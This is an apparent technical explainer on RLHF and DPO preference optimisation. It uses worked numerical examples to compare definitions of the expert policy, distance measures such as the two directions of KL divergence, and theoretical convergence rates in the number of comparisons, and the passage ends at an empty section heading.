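# Preference dataset size and how closely an aligned policy approximates an expert policy

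## Preference data, preference optimisation and what dataset size counts

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then collect judgements, from people or another language model, that one response to a prompt is better than another. Training on these judgements makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. One advantage of this method is that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

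Comparisons cost money, so developers want to know how many they need. Theorists ask how fast the trained model approaches an ideal one as the number of comparisons, n, grows. A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and a language model is one example. The reference policy is the model before preference optimisation, and the expert policy is the target that training should approximate.

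### What one comparison records

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. One response explains the scattering of sunlight in two sentences, while the other is correct but rambles for a page. A labeller picks the short one, though another labeller might not. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, describes this kind of disagreement. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference in reward:

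$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here r_1 and r_2 are the rewards of the two responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If the short answer has reward 2 and the long one reward 1, labellers prefer the short one 73% of the time. A gap of 3 would raise that to 95%, and a gap of zero would lower it to 50%. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt.

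Preference labels are noisy in practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement between training labellers. If every pair had the same reward gap and labellers judged independently, that rate would imply a gap of about 1.6, and a single label would favour the higher-reward response about 84% of the time. Real gaps vary from pair to pair, so these figures are only a rough guide to how reliable a single label is.

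### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons in two stages. The first fits a reward model r, a network that outputs a single number for a prompt x and response y. Training maximises the likelihood of the observed labels under the Bradley-Terry model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one.

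In the second stage the policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards responses with high scores. The reward model is accurate only on responses fairly similar to those in its training data, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

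The number β is the regularisation strength. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and a small β lets it move further away to increase reward. Human labels are used only in the first stage. InstructGPT's reward model had 33,000 training prompts with rankings, and its reinforcement learning stage had another 31,000 prompts, which do not count towards n because they had no human labels.

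### KL divergence and its two directions

The penalty term is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over responses drawn from P, of the log of the ratio of each response's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q usually changes the value, sometimes by a lot.

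A trained policy that almost never gives a response the expert policy gives half the time can look very bad under forward KL, KL(expert‖trained), but only moderately bad under reverse KL, KL(trained‖expert). For example, if a prompt has two possible responses, and the expert gives each a probability of 0.5 while the trained policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01, forward KL is 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64. If the trained policy's probabilities shift to 0.9999 and 0.0001, forward KL rises to 3.91, but reverse KL rises only to 0.692. In this example, forward KL has no upper limit, while reverse KL can't exceed log 2, or about 0.693.

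The direction of the KL divergence also affects what training produces. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes forward KL as mass-covering, because minimising it spreads probability over the target's full range of behaviour, and reverse KL as mode-seeking, because minimising it concentrates probability on a few high-reward regions. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers minimises forward KL.

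### From RLHF to direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the RLHF objective without a separate reward model. The derivation that Rafailov and colleagues give is short. Fix one prompt and write out the KL term, so that the objective becomes the average, over responses drawn from π, of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

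$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right)$$

The denominator is nearly a policy, except that its values do not sum to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

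The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy under the penalty, provided the model can represent it.

In the sky example, suppose the reference policy gives the short answer with probability 0.2 and the rambling one with probability 0.8, with rewards 2 and 1 as before. The optimal policy then gives the short answer with probability 0.40 at β = 1, 0.65 at β = 0.5 and 0.9998 at β = 0.1. An "expert" in this sense can still ramble six times in ten, as it does at β = 1, because a larger change would add more penalty than reward. Other work defines the expert differently. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, use the term for the distribution that produced the preferred responses.

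The next step is to solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels. In the example at β = 1 the two log-ratios are 0.70 and −0.30, and their difference is 1, exactly the original gap in reward. Putting a trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and maximising the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss:

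$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left(\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

Each comparison requires four probabilities, two from the trained policy and two from the reference policy. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and it is larger when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, observe that RLHF and DPO share the minimiser π* when the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. This result applies to the ideal objectives, with the true reward and unlimited data, and does not establish how close either method comes to π* with n comparisons.

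### Offline and on-policy data

The sampling policy is whatever produced the responses being compared. With offline data, the comparisons are fixed before training starts. With on-policy data, the policy being trained generates the responses, and a judge labels them during training. RLHF combines elements of both. Its reward model may be trained entirely on offline comparisons, but the reinforcement learning stage uses that model to score new responses from the current policy, which adds no new human judgement.

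In the standard description of DPO, the reference policy is also the sampling policy, but even the first experiments departed from this. For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues reused comparisons of outputs from a different, similarly trained model, and for dialogue they used transcripts from an unknown model. More recent datasets can use two sampling policies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the preference data for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the preferred responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one generated the rejected responses. He also uses "on-policy" in a weaker sense, for datasets in which only some of the responses come from the model in training. The source of the responses affects how useful each comparison is, because a comparison provides little information about responses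 unlike the two it contains (the problem of coverage).

### Four counts that share one name

"Dataset size" can refer to the number of distinct prompts, comparisons per prompt, responses sampled per prompt before pairs are chosen, or training passes over the data. Only the first two determine n, which is their product when every prompt has the same number of comparisons.

These counts can differ widely within one project. K responses to a prompt form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, giving 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt, so its 33,000 prompts correspond to about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. In their sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 prompts and used all six pairs, for 150,000 comparisons. They then trained the RLHF reward model for three passes over the data. *From Normative Frameworks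 to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset with 5,386 comparisons on 2,243 prompts.

Other projects sample several responses per prompt and discard most of the possible pairs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt, scoring them with a judge model, and normally keeping only the best and the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) selects seven responses per prompt from a larger sample, which allows 21 pairs, but trains each of its 21 policies on just one type of pair. Sampling more responses here changes which comparisons enter the dataset without adding more of them.

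So a report of 10,000 comparisons leaves a good deal open. The table gives three datasets of that size.

| Design | Distinct prompts | Comparisons per prompt | Responses sampled | Independent reward gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair per prompt | 10,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Many pairs, no response reused | 100 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Many pairs among 15 responses | 100 | 100 | 1,500 | 1,400 |

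The last column counts the differences in reward, or gaps, that the labels can help estimate. Fifteen responses to a prompt form 105 pairs, but 14 gaps determine all the others by addition, so the count for 100 prompts is 1,400. That gives about seven labels per gap, which averages out much of the noise, but the training data contain only 100 prompts. With one pair per prompt, the data cover about a hundred times as many prompts, but each gap has only one noisy label. Which design is better depends on how well what is learned from one prompt generalises to others.

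Theoretical work usually assumes the one-pair design. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a typical version, in which each data point has a prompt drawn from a prompt distribution, two responses sampled independently from a policy, and a random label. Pairs that share a prompt do not fit that description, and neither do pairs made of the responses a judge rated best and worst of four. Rankings fit it even less well, because a ranking of nine responses has 362,880 possible outcomes and so holds at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent pairwise labels could hold.

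When the InstructGPT developers shuffled all the comparisons from their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each of the K responses to a prompt could appear in up to K − 1 separate updates. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt together solved the problem. Training for extra passes also risks overfitting and adds no labels. Lambert reports that reward models are most commonly trained for one pass.

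Some evidence also suggests that new prompts help more than new pairs on old ones. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented training recipe, tests DPO on the same 64,000 prompts with 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 comparisons. The larger sets brought no significant overall gain and slightly lower scores on three benchmarks, but adding unique prompts improved performance. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, reaches a similar conclusion about repeated prompts. The Tulu totals overstate how much information the extra comparisons add, because each prompt had only four responses, and going from one pair to all six raises the number of independent reward gaps only from one to three. Both reports measure benchmark performance rather than distance to an expert policy.

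### The question in precise form

Let π_n be the policy that results from training on n comparisons, and let D(π_n, π*) be some measure of its distance from the expert policy π*. The question is whether D shrinks as n grows, how fast, and whether it shrinks to zero. Halving D takes twice as many comparisons if D falls in proportion to 1/n, and four times as many if it falls in proportion to 1/√n. D may also level off above zero, for example because the model cannot represent the expert policy, and after that more comparisons of the same kind don't reduce it. An answer has to specify π*, the measure D, and what else grows with n, since comparisons can be added through new prompts or through more pairs on old ones.

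Many results concern the reward gained over the reference policy, not distance from the expert policy. By the derivation above, a policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is exactly β KL(π‖π*), averaged over prompts. Reward without the penalty has no such link to distance, so training could raise it well past the expert's level while moving the policy further from the expert. In the sky example at β = 1, the expert policy has an average reward of 1.4. The untrained reference policy has an average reward of 1.2 and a reverse KL from the expert of 0.10, while a policy that always gives the short answer has a reward of 2 and a reverse KL of 0.90.

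## What counts as the expert policy, and how distance from it is measured

Theorists use four policies as the target of preference optimisation: the best policy under the KL penalty, the distribution of responses that labellers chose, a language model whose own probabilities generate the preferences, and the policy that maximises reward. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect training, the resulting policy would depend on which of these was the target.

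A small example shows how far apart they are. A prompt asks for a dinner suggestion, and the only possible responses are curry, soup and salad. Their Bradley-Terry scores, which are the exponentials of their rewards, are 4, 2 and 1. People therefore prefer curry to soup, and soup to salad, two times in three, and they prefer curry to salad four times in five. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. Labellers compare only different responses, and see each of the three pairs equally often.

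### Four definitions

The regularised optimum is the policy π* from the DPO derivation, obtained by multiplying each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) both measure error as how far a policy falls short of π* on the penalised objective. With β = 0.5 the multiplier is the square of the score, so the three responses have weights 16, 4 and 1, and curry gets a probability of 16/21, or 0.762.

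Teng Xiao and colleagues call the distribution of chosen responses the expert policy. Curry wins 2/3 of its comparisons with soup and 4/5 of those with salad, and each of the three pairings supplies a third of the data, so curry makes up 0.489 of the chosen responses. This share depends on which pairs the labellers see as well as on what they like. If 80% of the comparisons were soup against salad, with 10% for each of the other pairs, curry's share would fall to 0.147 even if the labellers' preferences stayed the same. When labellers compare all pairs of K responses equally often, even a response that always wins has a share of only 2/K, or 2% when there are 100 responses.

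*Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes instead that there is an ideal language model, written q here, and that its probabilities generate the labels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{q(y_1 \mid x)^{\gamma}}{q(y_1 \mid x)^{\gamma} + q(y_2 \mid x)^{\gamma}}$$

The power γ sets how strongly differences in probability show up in people's choices. Matching this formula to the Bradley-Terry model makes q proportional to e^(r/γ), so with γ = 1 the target gives curry a probability of 4/7, or 0.571. The target with γ = 1 has several names. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, call it the annotator's implicit preference distribution. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call it the preference matching policy. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit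 Preference Optimization*, call it BT-optimal.

The reward maximiser always suggests curry. It is the natural target for theories whose guarantees concern only reward. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues point out that maximising reward without a penalty turns a 51% to 49% split of opinion among labellers into 100% to 0%.

| Target | Curry | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses | 0.489 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
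| Target language model, γ = 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Regularised optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.190 | 0.048 |
| Reward maximiser | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these targets become nearly the same at particular settings. As β falls towards zero, the regularised optimum approaches the reward maximiser. It gives curry a probability of 0.938 at β = 0.25 and 0.999 at β = 0.1. Hu and colleagues observed this in a test with three responses whose BT-optimal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where DPO with a regularisation strength of 0.00001 put all its probability on the top response.

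When the reference policy is uniform, the regularised optimum also equals the target language model with γ = β. With a non-uniform reference policy, the two differ. If the reference policy gives curry, soup and salad probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the regularised optimum at β = 1 gives curry only 0.25, while the target language model with γ = 1 still gives it 0.571. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues regard this as a bias in RLHF, because the trained policy inherits the bias of an unaligned reference policy even when the reward model is perfect. Dumoulin and colleagues derive the same limit for DPO and reproduce it in a one-dimensional simulation. They add that DPO would recover the annotator's distribution if annotators judged responses relative to their probability under the reference policy.

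No setting of β or γ turns the target language model into the distribution of chosen responses. In the table, the target language model makes curry twice as likely as soup and soup twice as likely as salad. The corresponding ratios among chosen responses are 1.47 and 1.88, and no single power turns both into 2. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) prove the general version for continuous quantities, where the correction that converts the density of winners into the density behind the choices varies from point to point. They estimate that correction and use it to recover the beliefs of simulated experts from hundreds to thousands of comparisons. The chosen responses therefore contain the information needed to recover the expert's distribution, though copying them isn't enough to recover it.

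### Whether RLHF imitates the chosen responses

Teng Xiao and colleagues nevertheless argue that RLHF is a form of imitation learning, with the chosen responses as the demonstrations. Their argument begins with a policy built from a reward function, π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)) / Z_r(x), where Z_r(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Imitation means minimising forward KL from the chosen responses to this policy, which amounts to minimising

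$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)}\left(-r(x,y_w) + \log \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)}\right)$$

The sum runs over every possible response, so to make it tractable, they replace the reference policy with one that gives probability one half to each of the two responses in the comparison. Up to a constant, the expression then becomes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is the loss that trains an RLHF reward model. The reinforcement learning stage also minimises a divergence, the reverse KL from the trained policy to the policy that the learned reward defines. They conclude that at β = 1 the chosen responses, the reward-based policy and the trained policy have the same distribution.

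The dinner example contradicts this conclusion. Without the replacement, forward KL reaches zero when the reward-based policy equals the distribution of chosen responses, which gives curry a probability of 0.489. The learned rewards of curry and soup then differ by 0.383, which implies that people prefer curry to soup 59.5% of the time, but the true figure is 66.7%. With the replacement, training recovers the true reward difference of 0.693, and the policy gives curry a probability of 0.571. So the two losses have different minimisers, and RLHF at β = 1 reaches the target language model with γ = 1.

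The error comes from taking the logarithm of an average over only two responses. At the true rewards, the average of e^r over all three responses is 7/3, and its logarithm is 0.847. The averages for the three pairs are 3, 2.5 and 1.5, which also average 7/3, but their logarithms average 0.807. The difference is small, but it changes with the rewards, so it moves the minimum. Collecting more comparisons does not remove the error, because each one still contains two responses. The replacement would be exact only if there were just two possible responses and the reference policy were uniform.

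Teng Xiao and colleagues also hold that fine-tuning on chosen responses and RLHF should reach the same optimum, given full coverage and unlimited computation. In the example they end at 0.489 and 0.571. This does not make the chosen responses an incoherent target. The training method that the same paper proposes aims at them directly and drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. But a result about approaching the chosen responses does not carry over to standard RLHF or DPO. (Imitating a person or model that supplies demonstrations is a separate matter, since a labeller who picks the better of two responses might have written neither.)

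### The case for a target language model

*Beyond RLHF* questions whether the RLHF objective should be a target. Existing guarantees typically show that a method converges to the best policy under that objective with the true reward. The paper calls this a tautology because such a guarantee gives no reason to want that policy. Comparisons contain preferences, not rewards, so the paper argues that maximising reward is a choice that needs justifying.

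The paper also describes a dilemma about β. A regulariser normally compensates for a shortage of data, so its weight should fall to zero as data accumulate. If β does fall to zero, RLHF's policy collapses onto a single response, which is a poor language model. If β stays fixed, the reference policy keeps influencing the result no matter how many comparisons arrive. The proposed correction adds an entropy term, where entropy H(π) is the average of −log π and is larger for more varied policies:

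$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) + \gamma H(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

With β = 0, the solution is proportional to e^(r/γ), which is the target language model. The paper proves that forward KL from this target falls in proportion to 1/n for three training methods. In its small simulation, with random distributions and a vocabulary of ten, ordinary RLHF's distance from the target levelled off above zero, even with the best β for each n, while the corrected version's kept falling. The simulated labels came from the target model, so the result confirms that RLHF doesn't reach this target, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences come from such a model.

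The dilemma is also weaker for a developer who wants to keep some of the reference policy, which contains knowledge of language that comparisons don't supply. When Jiancong Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy term on OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Natural text normally has low perplexity. The gap was far smaller on the larger Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 with the entropy term and 5.48 with RLHF. They suggest that perplexity rises because there is an enormous number of meaningless responses, to which the reward model can still assign some probability.

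Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose there is one good answer and a million strings of gibberish, each with a reward 10 lower. Labellers would prefer the good answer to any given string 99.995% of the time, but the target language model with γ = 1 would produce gibberish 98% of the time, because a million tiny probabilities add up. With γ = 0.5 it would do so only 0.2% of the time. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues dealt with the problem by matching preferences only among responses that resemble natural language. *Beyond RLHF* keeps a KL penalty to the reference policy in its experiments with language models.

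### Whether preferences reveal a model's probabilities

Dumoulin and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the assumption that labels reflect a language model's probabilities. They doubt both that annotators choose in this way and that the distribution behind their choices would make a good policy. They use length as an example. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), so each long text has a very low probability, even under a model that writes only long texts.

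They tested this with models trained on news sentences. They trained one model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then used its probabilities in the formula, with γ = 1, to choose between sentences. The formula chose sentences of 20 tokens or fewer over sentences of 30 or more about 97% of the time, although the model almost never generates short ones. Changing γ would make the preference stronger or weaker but could not reverse it for any pair. When they adjusted the probabilities for length, the formula chose the shorter sentence only about 5% of the time. An annotator whose ideal is a long answer would presumably choose long answers, so the unadjusted formula gives the wrong preference in this case.

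*Beyond RLHF* answers the objection that its assumption is too strong by noting that the Bradley-Terry model is standard and that its approach makes explicit what other methods leave implicit. This is a reasonable defense of the Bradley-Terry model, but the further step from scores to a language model's probabilities is harder to defend with data. Hu and colleagues show that any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model can also be written as ratios of a policy's probabilities, and the same is true for every value of γ. In the dinner example, the same labels fit a target that suggests curry 57% of the time (γ = 1) and one that suggests it 76% of the time (γ = 0.5). More comparisons would improve the score estimates but would not show which of these targets is the expert. *Beyond RLHF* treats γ as a setting for the developer to choose, typically between 0 and 1.

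### Five measures of distance

For a fixed target, the result still depends on the measure. Besides the two directions of KL divergence, theorists use total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Experimenters more often report average reward or win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained policy's response to an opponent's. In the next table, the expert is the regularised optimum at β = 0.5, and the policy compared with it moves from the reference towards always suggesting curry. The two intermediate policies are the optima for β = 1 and β = 0.25. Win rate is against the reference policy, and identical responses count as half a win.

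| Policy | Curry | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.431 | 0.560 | 0.429 | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 0.571 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.190 | 0.990 | 56.7% |
| Expert (β = 0.5) | 0.762 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.188 | 61.1% |
| Optimum for β = 0.25 | 0.938 | 0.188 | 0.116 | 0.176 | 1.341 | 64.5% |
| Always curry | 1 | infinite | 0.272 | 0.238 | 1.386 | 65.6% |

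Win rate and average reward rise steadily down the table, but every measure of distance falls to zero at the expert and then rises again. A developer who watched only win rate would see it improve from 61.1% to 65.6% while the policy moved away from the expert. The distance measures can also rank policies differently. The optimum for β = 1 is closer to the expert than the optimum for β = 0.25 by KL in both directions, but further away by total variation.

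A policy can also match the expert's reward without being close to the expert policy. For example, a policy that suggests curry six times in seven and salad otherwise has the same average reward and win rate as the expert. But its reverse KL from the expert is 0.258, and its forward KL is infinite because it never suggests soup.

Reverse KL does have an exact link to the penalised objective, which follows from the DPO derivation. Write J(π) for that objective and fix one prompt. The derivation rewrote it as J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). At π = π* the KL term is zero, so J(π*) = β log Z, and subtracting leaves

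$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The reference row of the table can be used to check the identity. The expert scores 0.973 on the penalised objective and the reference policy scores 0.693, so the shortfall is 0.280, which is half of 0.560. Dividing a bound on the shortfall by β gives a bound on reverse KL from the regularised optimum, so results from one theory can be translated directly into the other. The same shortfall allows a larger distance when β is small. The identity holds even when the model cannot represent π*.

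Other conversions give only bounds. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, in either direction. The difference in average reward is at most total variation times the range of possible rewards. So a policy with small KL from the expert must have nearly the expert's reward, but a policy with nearly the expert's reward can still have large KL from the expert, as the policy that never suggests soup shows. Because of the square root, if KL falls in proportion to 1/n, these inequalities guarantee only a 1/√n rate for total variation and the reward difference. Bounds between forward and reverse KL can be much looser. *Beyond RLHF* relates the two by a factor that grows exponentially with its bound on the policies' log-probabilities, and this factor could be very large for long responses.

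Outside simulations nobody knows the expert's probabilities, so experiments on language models rely on substitutes. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues treat a learned reward model as the source of the true preferences and report the KL divergence between the trained policy and the distribution implied by that model. On Llama-2-7B, the divergence was 2.23 for ordinary RLHF and 1.57 for their method. Any error in the reward model carries over to this target. *Beyond RLHF*, whose theory concerns forward KL, reports win rates and reward-model scores on its language tasks, neither of which measures how close a policy is to the target language model. In its summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO had a clearly higher reward-model score than the paper's closest alternative (2.66 against 2.38) but no advantage in win rate (47.3% against 49.1%).

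## How fast the error falls as comparisons are added

Under the usual theoretical assumptions, the KL divergence between the trained policy and the expert falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, while the shortfall in plain reward falls in proportion to 1/√n. A developer with 10,000 comparisons would need 100,000 to cut the KL divergence to a tenth of its current value, and a million to do the same for the reward shortfall.

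The two rates are compatible because, by Pinsker's inequality, a 1/n rate for KL implies only a 1/√n rate for reward. If ten times as much data cuts KL from 0.02 to 0.002, the bound on total variation falls from 0.10 to 0.032.

### A 1/n bound for a target language model

The most direct result about distance comes from *Beyond RLHF*, where the expert is a target language model q whose probabilities, raised to the power γ, generate the labels. Training searches a class Π of candidate policies for the one that makes the observed labels most likely. It minimises the average of

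$$-\log \sigma\left(\gamma \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

which is the DPO loss without the reference policy. Each comparison has its own prompt and two responses drawn independently from the sampling policy.

The theorem needs three further assumptions. Realisability means that q is one of the candidates in Π, and Π must be finite. The rewards must also be bounded. A policy's implied reward for a response is γ log π(y|x), and after subtracting its average over the sampled responses, it must lie between −γR and γR for some number R. Finally, coverage must be finite: for every candidate, the average squared error in this centred reward must be at most C times as large on the expert's responses as on the sampled ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy π_n then satisfies

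$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_n(\cdot \mid x)\big) \;\le\; A \cdot \frac{C}{\gamma^2} \cdot \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of candidates and A is a constant that depends on R and γ.

The number of candidates appears only as a logarithm, so doubling it adds 0.69 to the numerator. Lowering the allowed failure probability δ from 5% to 0.5% adds 2.3. The coverage constant C is 1 if the expert supplied the responses, and it can be very large if the sampling policy rarely produces responses like the expert's. A smaller γ makes people's choices closer to random, and halving it quadruples C/γ².

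### From labels to probabilities

The first of the proof's four steps bounds the error in the predicted preference probabilities. A wrong candidate can fit the labels better than q only by luck, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the number of comparisons, n, grows. Accounting for every candidate in the class bounds the average squared error by 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.004, which corresponds to a typical error of about six percentage points.

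The next step inverts the logistic function to convert errors in probability into errors in reward. When people are evenly split between two responses, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the preference probability corresponds to an error of 0.004 in the reward gap. When the true gap is 5 and people prefer one response 99.3% of the time, the same error corresponds to about 0.15. Labels for lopsided pairs therefore give little information about the size of the gap. The bound R limits how lopsided a pair can be, but it introduces a factor of e^(4γR) into the squared reward error.

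So far the errors concern responses like those in the dataset. Coverage carries them over to the expert's responses, multiplying the squared error by at most C. (C need not stay fixed if the policy supplies new responses during training, as *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses.)

The last step turns squared reward error into KL. Let ρ(y) be the trained policy's probability for a response divided by the expert's. Forward KL is the average of −ln ρ over the expert's responses. The average of ρ over those responses is exactly 1, because the trained policy's probabilities sum to one, so adding ρ − 1 inside the average changes nothing:

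$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_n) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big(\rho(y) - 1 - \ln \rho(y)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big(\ln \rho(y)\big)^2$$

The approximation holds when ρ is close to 1. The first-order errors from responses the policy makes too likely cancel those from responses it makes too unlikely, which leaves only a squared term.

In the dinner example with γ = 1, the expert suggests curry with probability 4/7. If training overstates curry's reward by 0.1, forward KL is 0.00122, and if it overstates it by 0.01, forward KL is 0.0000122. A tenfold smaller reward error therefore gives a hundredfold smaller KL. Since reward errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, KL shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

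### How the curvature of the loss enters

An earlier proof followed much the same route but ended with a slower rate. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, studied a broad family of offline methods that includes DPO. Their expert is the policy that minimises the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO, when people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this is the regularised optimum. Their bound on forward KL from this expert is

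$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}$$

Here ε is the trained policy's expected loss minus the expert's, C is again a coverage constant, and R bounds the log-ratios of probabilities. The constant c measures the curvature of the loss, or how steeply it rises as a predicted gap moves away from the correct one.

Agarwal and colleagues assume ε is typically of order 1/√n, so the square roots make the bound fall only as n^(−1/4). Cutting the error tenfold would then require 10,000 times as much data. Under these assumptions, maximum likelihood can achieve an ε of order 1/n, which improves the rate to 1/√n. *Beyond RLHF* reaches 1/n by also replacing the square root with the quadratic step. These differences come from the analysis, so the slower rates aren't evidence that DPO learns more slowly. The quadratic step requires only that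 probability ratios are bounded and probabilities sum to one, so it should also work for DPO's own expert.

The curvature c also matters, and it depends on the choice of loss. The logistic loss in DPO has a curvature of 0.25 when the predicted gap is zero, 0.105 when it is 2 and 0.0066 when it is 5. A squared loss, which the DPO variant IPO uses, has the same curvature everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that squared loss is ideal in terms of the final bound.

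But squared loss fits a different model of people's choices, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge is less realistic. If people prefer a response with probability p, a gap of 2p − 1 minimises squared loss, while a gap of log(p/(1 − p)) minimises logistic loss. In the dinner example, the gaps for squared loss are 0.333 between curry and soup, 0.333 between soup and salad, and 0.6 between curry and salad. No policy can satisfy all three, because the first two add up to 0.667. The gaps for logistic loss are 0.693, 0.693 and 1.386, and the first two add up to the third. So the realisability assumption fails for squared loss here, and the bound does not apply.

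They also ran a small test on a standard summarisation benchmark. IPO's squared loss outperformed DPO's logistic loss, and dropping the reference policy from the loss made the results slightly but consistently worse. They attribute the squared loss's advantage to curvature, but another difference between the losses could also explain it. For a single labelled pair, logistic loss keeps falling however large the predicted gap grows, while squared loss starts to rise once the gap passes its target. A test of the curvature explanation would have to separate the effect of curvature from the effect of this difference.

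### Adding a reward model

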